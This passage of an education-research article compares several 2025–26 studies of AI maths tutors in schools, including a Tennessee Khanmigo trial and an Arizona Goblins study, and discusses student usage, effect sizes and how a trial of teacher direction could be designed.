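### Time to practise, but little conversation

Schools in Tennessee got students to practise, but not to talk to the AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools where students behind in maths already attended daily small-group remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks questions and withholds answers. The software chose each student's problems based on their test scores, and teachers could adjust the choice and monitor progress.

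The other grades had their usual remedial sessions, with small-group teaching, worksheets or other maths software. Only four schools used no software in these sessions. Attendance was 94% in both groups, so extra teaching time doesn't explain the results.

Students assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 SD per school year. In the second year, they practised more and gained 0.08 SD. Some left the remedial sessions because their maths had improved. For those who stayed all year, the estimated second-year gain was 0.14 SD, but this assumes that students who left got no lasting benefit.

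The gain is about what Khan Academy would probably have produced without AI. A separate study of the platform found that each hour of practice without Khanmigo added about 0.005 SD on average, and almost 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Students in the Tennessee programme practised for 10.8 hours in the second year, which at those rates would give between 0.05 and 0.09 SD, and the measured gain was 0.08 SD. Khanmigo may have added a few hundredths of an SD, but practice alone could explain the whole gain.

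Nearly all the students (96%) used Khanmigo at some point, but the typical (median) student wrote to it on just one practice day in three, and in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. The messages were often very short.

| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions | 39% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 15% |
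| Low effort, such as "idk" | 13% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9% |

The bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign. If Khanmigo asks Owen what 3 times 2 is, "6" is a good reply. But students rarely explained their thinking and mostly kept quiet when they got stuck. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

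In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to reach by having it open by default soon after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, the chat was the lesson's main activity and the teacher had written the first message. That may explain why students there talked to the AI so much more, though the AI tools and the classes also differed in many other ways.

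### Teacher-assigned problems in Arizona

Teachers had more control in a study of Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. They decided which problems to assign to which students and could upload their own. Barshay reports that about 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to the website in 2025–26. The tutor could help by text or speech, using a cartoon version of the student's teacher, and could read the student's work on a virtual whiteboard.

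Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used it less or not at all. This doesn't show that Goblins helped, because students weren't randomly assigned to use it and the regular users may have been more motivated. Teachers who set work every week may also have been better organised. The programme encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students, which could have biased the comparison in the other direction.

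The 0.11 SD gain also looks large for the amount of practice. Fifty problems at five minutes each would take about four hours, which at the Tennessee rate would add roughly 0.03 SD. Goblins could be much more effective per hour, or some students may have done far more than fifty problems. But much of the gain seems more likely to reflect differences in the kinds of student who used it. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial.

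About half the students reached two problems a week, an unusually high share for learning software. But two problems is a low target, and only 6% of students used Goblins for the more commonly recommended half an hour a week. Teacher-assigned work may have got many students to practise, but most of them only a little.

### How the studies compare

| | Sierra Leone | Maryland | Tennessee | Arizona |
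|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Grades 7 and 8 | Undergraduates | Grades 6 to 8, behind in maths | Middle school |
| Who chose the task | Teacher | Student | Software, with teacher adjustments | Teacher |
| Time set aside | Two maths lessons a week | None | Daily remedial session | Up to the teacher |
| Who watched the work | Teacher, walking around | Nobody during use | Teacher or specialist with a small group | Varied |
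| Planned discussion afterwards | Yes | No | No | No |
| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Students who used Goblins less or not at all |
| Amount of use | About 15 hours in the term | 15% ever used it | About 30 minutes of practice a week, with few messages to the AI | Half did two problems a week |
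| What chance decided | Which classes used Gemini | Which instructors added the assistant | Which grades used the programme | Nothing |
| Result | +0.26 SD | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | +0.11 SD, cause unknown |

The four studies in the table covered different students, subjects and tools, so they are weak evidence that more direction produces better results. Sierra Leone had the most direction and the largest gain, and Maryland had the least direction and the only loss, but the Maryland loss probably has little to do with how anyone used the AI. The Tennessee students also had many more sources of help than those in Sierra Leone, so there was less for an AI to add.

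The table supports the narrower conclusion that most students used the software when schools set aside time for it, but most didn't when they had to find the time themselves. The Tennessee records also show that giving students time with a tutor isn't enough to make them ask it anything.

### Has anyone tested the teacher's part?

None of these studies randomly varied what the teacher did while keeping the AI the same. In Sierra Leone, classes were randomly assigned to get both Gemini and the new kind of lesson, or neither. Google's researchers say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's, which is plausible, but their trial can't show it.

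The nearest test in a school used human tutors instead of class teachers. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2026 experiment by Robinson and colleagues with a literacy program in American elementary schools. Students used the program for only minutes a week, even with time set aside. Assigning human tutors to encourage them raised their use but not their achievement. LA School Report describes what is probably the same study, in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Encouragement may have failed to raise achievement because even the higher use was too low, or because the extra minutes weren't very productive.

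Guiding students on how to use an AI may work better than just encouraging them to use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026) tested both approaches with a chatbot for an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. Before the midterm, randomised encouragement increased students' reported use but not their scores. Before the final exam, randomised guidance on using the chatbot for learning made their conversations more like tutoring and improved their exam performance. Because the encouragement and guidance came before different exams, the study doesn't compare them directly. But it is the best evidence here that direction itself can affect learning, at least for students at a selective university.

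In a smaller study reported by UMass Amherst, an economics professor encouraged one class of 29 students to use AI with structured guidance and barred another class of 28 from using it. The AI class was more engaged and confident, but exam scores didn't measurably differ. With so few students, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, of around 0.75 standard deviations.

Support for teachers may also matter. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied supervised help for Indian schools using Khan Academy. They argue that software often disappoints because schools must fix technical problems and rearrange lessons before they know whether it will work. Teachers would struggle to direct students' use of AI if half the tablets couldn't connect.

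A direct test would compare three groups of classes. Two groups would use the same AI for the same number of hours. In the first, students would use it however they liked, and in the second, the teacher would set the problem, watch the work and lead a discussion afterwards. The third group would have the same teacher-led lessons with worksheets instead of AI. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the teacher's direction, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the AI.

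Such a trial would have to be large. Judging by the margin of error in Sierra Leone, it would need about 125 classes across any two groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 SD. If teacher direction adds only 0.1 SD, which would still be worthwhile at such a low cost, the trial would need about 500 classes.
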